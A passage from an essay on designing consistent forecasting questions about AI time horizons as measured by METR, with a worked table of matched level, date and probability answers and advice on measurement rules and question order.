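The critic in the forum post also feared that the scenarios would act as an anchor and make fast progress look normal. Even the slow one has AI handling about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and none describes a standstill. The author replied that "best matching" covers slower outcomes too, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. LEAP asked only one version of the question, so we can't tell from its results whether the scenarios influenced the answers. Giving half of the panel a fourth option with almost no progress would have tested this.

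### A set of questions that check one another

A forecaster's answers about level, date and probability should fit together, so an organiser can use each to check the others. Suppose that the best public model has an 80% horizon of 20 hours at the end of 2026. A forecaster expects it to double every six months, and is unsure of the level at any later date by a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings. Consistent answers would look like this:

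| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What will the longest 80% horizon be at the end of June 2027? | Median of 40 hours |
| What will it be at the end of 2027? | 20% chance of less than 33 hours, median of 80, 20% chance of more than about 190 |
| When will it first reach 160 hours? | 20% chance by November 2027, 50% by June 2028, 80% by February 2029 |
| How likely is it to reach 160 hours by the end of 2027? | 25% |
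| How likely is it to be between 40 and 160 hours at the end of 2027? | 50% |

The 25% in the fourth row must be both the chance that the level is at least 160 hours at the end of 2027 and the chance that it reaches 160 hours by then. If the forecaster answers 25% to one question and 10% to the other, the organiser can point out the conflict and ask which answer to change. If the forecaster's median date is 2030, the organiser can ask what would delay the doubling from 80 to 160 hours for two years or more. A chip shortage or a likely stall might be a good reason. A forecaster who has no reason has probably judged the two periods on different scales, as the students did.

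The last row applies Jørgensen and Teigen's format, with a range wide enough for it to work. The June question gives feedback after six months. An organiser could also ask for the probability that no model reaches 160 hours by the end of 2035, because a bell curve gives almost no weight to a permanent stall.

The questions also need rules about measurement. METR warns against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models, and in May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those it had not measured. A question about "any public model" could therefore have no known answer. A safer question would be what the longest horizon is that METR publishes by the end of March 2028 for a model released by the end of 2027.

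The question should also specify METR's method of calculation. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raises horizons by 28–47%. At a six-month doubling time, that would bring forward the date a given horizon is reached by two to three months without any change in the models. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure", so the question also needs a panel as a fallback.

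Because earlier answers influence later ones, half of the panel should see the level questions first and the other half the date questions. Everyone should answer all the questions before being shown any conflicts between their answers, and the organiser should keep these first answers alongside the revised ones. At the end of 2027, the organiser could compare the scores to see which order produced better forecasts and whether making the answers consistent had improved them.
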